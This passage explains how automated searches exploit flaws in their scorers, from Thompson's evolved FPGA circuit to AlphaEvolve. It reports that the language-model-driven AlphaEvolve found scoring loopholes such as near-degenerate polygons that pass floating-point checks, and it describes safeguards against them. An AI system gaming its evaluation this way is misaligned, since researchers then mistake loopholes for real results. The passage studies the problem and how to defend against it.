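Thompson's experiment contains both a resource and an exploit. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The experiment used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, described by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock, although each cell responds in a few billionths of a second. The evolutionary algorithm tested all 50 candidates in each generation on the real chip. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the two signals cleanly.

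To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and checked whether performance fell. Only 32 cells were needed, and some of these had no connection that could affect the output. Holding one of them constant still severely reduced the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that these unconnected cells acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

This quirk is physical rather than arithmetic, but the argument has the same form, because the algorithm scored the physical chip and not the nominal circuit in the wiring diagram. The coupling between unconnected cells is a resource by the definitions above, and evolution's use of it was only partly unprompted. Thompson had deliberately removed the usual design rules so that evolution could use any physical property of the chip, but he did not direct it towards this coupling.

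Exploiting hardware quirks can make a solution less reliable on other hardware or under other conditions. When Thompson moved his best evolved circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also made errors when the chip was much hotter or colder than during evolution. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The equivalent for a neural network would be to score each set of weights on several machines with different subnormal settings, so that only weights that work on all of them score well.

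The search exploited a flaw in the measuring equipment. The score compared the circuit's average output for the two signals, but the equipment gave slightly different readings for square waves of different frequencies. A useless circuit that copied its input to its output therefore earned a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this by giving the two readings weights that differed by only 0.7%, so that copying earned nothing. Even a small error can stop a search if exploiting it is easier than starting the real task.

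### Numerical tolerance in AI-driven mathematics

Recent searches use language models to propose changes, but their scorers have similar weaknesses. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, and an evaluator runs each program and scores the result. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and reported a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the scorer checked a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only a limited number of points.

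One of the problems is whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample needs exactly equal distances, but a floating-point program can only check that they are nearly equal. Four points within 10^-12 of each other pass almost any such check, because they are at practically the same distance from everything else. Georgiev and colleagues had to block false solutions that placed points very close together or very far apart. They rescaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided its error by the square of its shortest side, so a side of 10^-12 multiplies the error by 10^24. With this scoring, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant vertices for every vertex, but none with four. The paper describes the fix but does not say how the team noticed the problem.

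A language model can easily produce a degenerate polygon, because it can rewrite many lines of code at once and doesn't have to move the points together gradually. A search that uses one might even propose the constant 2^125, since OpenAI's post is public, though that would hardly count as an independent discovery. But flat scores can still be a problem for AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues found that it works best when a smooth score lets it improve step by step, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. Hints also matter. In one finite geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions as soon as the prompt stated what size was possible.

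For two other problems, the paper describes safeguards without reporting that the search had tried the trick in question. They are evidence of what experienced users expect, which is weaker than evidence of what happened:

- One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, so rounding errors can become large. The team required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100, which rules out nearly parallel cylinders that meet far away. AlphaEvolve still found an arrangement of seven with an error of about 10^-23, but could not get the error below 0.003 for eight.
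- Another problem concerns convex polygons formed by points in the plane. The scorer gave a score of minus infinity if two points were too close together or three were nearly in line, because rounding could then change the answer.

Each safeguard blocks a particular step of the general argument. Limiting the positions of points or cylinders keeps the search away from settings where the implemented score is unreliable. A penalty instead removes the gain in score from using such settings. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, gives an example in which the scorer may subtract a small amount for numerical instability. The penalty has to be larger than the gain from the error, which is hard to guarantee when nobody has found the error yet.

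Exact arithmetic removes the difference between the nominal and implemented scores. For a problem about points lying on lines, Georgiev and colleagues restricted the points' coordinates to whole numbers and the lines' slopes and intercepts to fractions, so the program could decide each case exactly. However, some arrangements of points and lines can't occur on such a grid, so the search can never find them.

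When exact arithmetic is too restrictive, a scorer can be designed so that its errors only lower the score. In one problem, the goal is to find the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors that were hard to control, so the team divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way through. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate of the true volume was 1.84.
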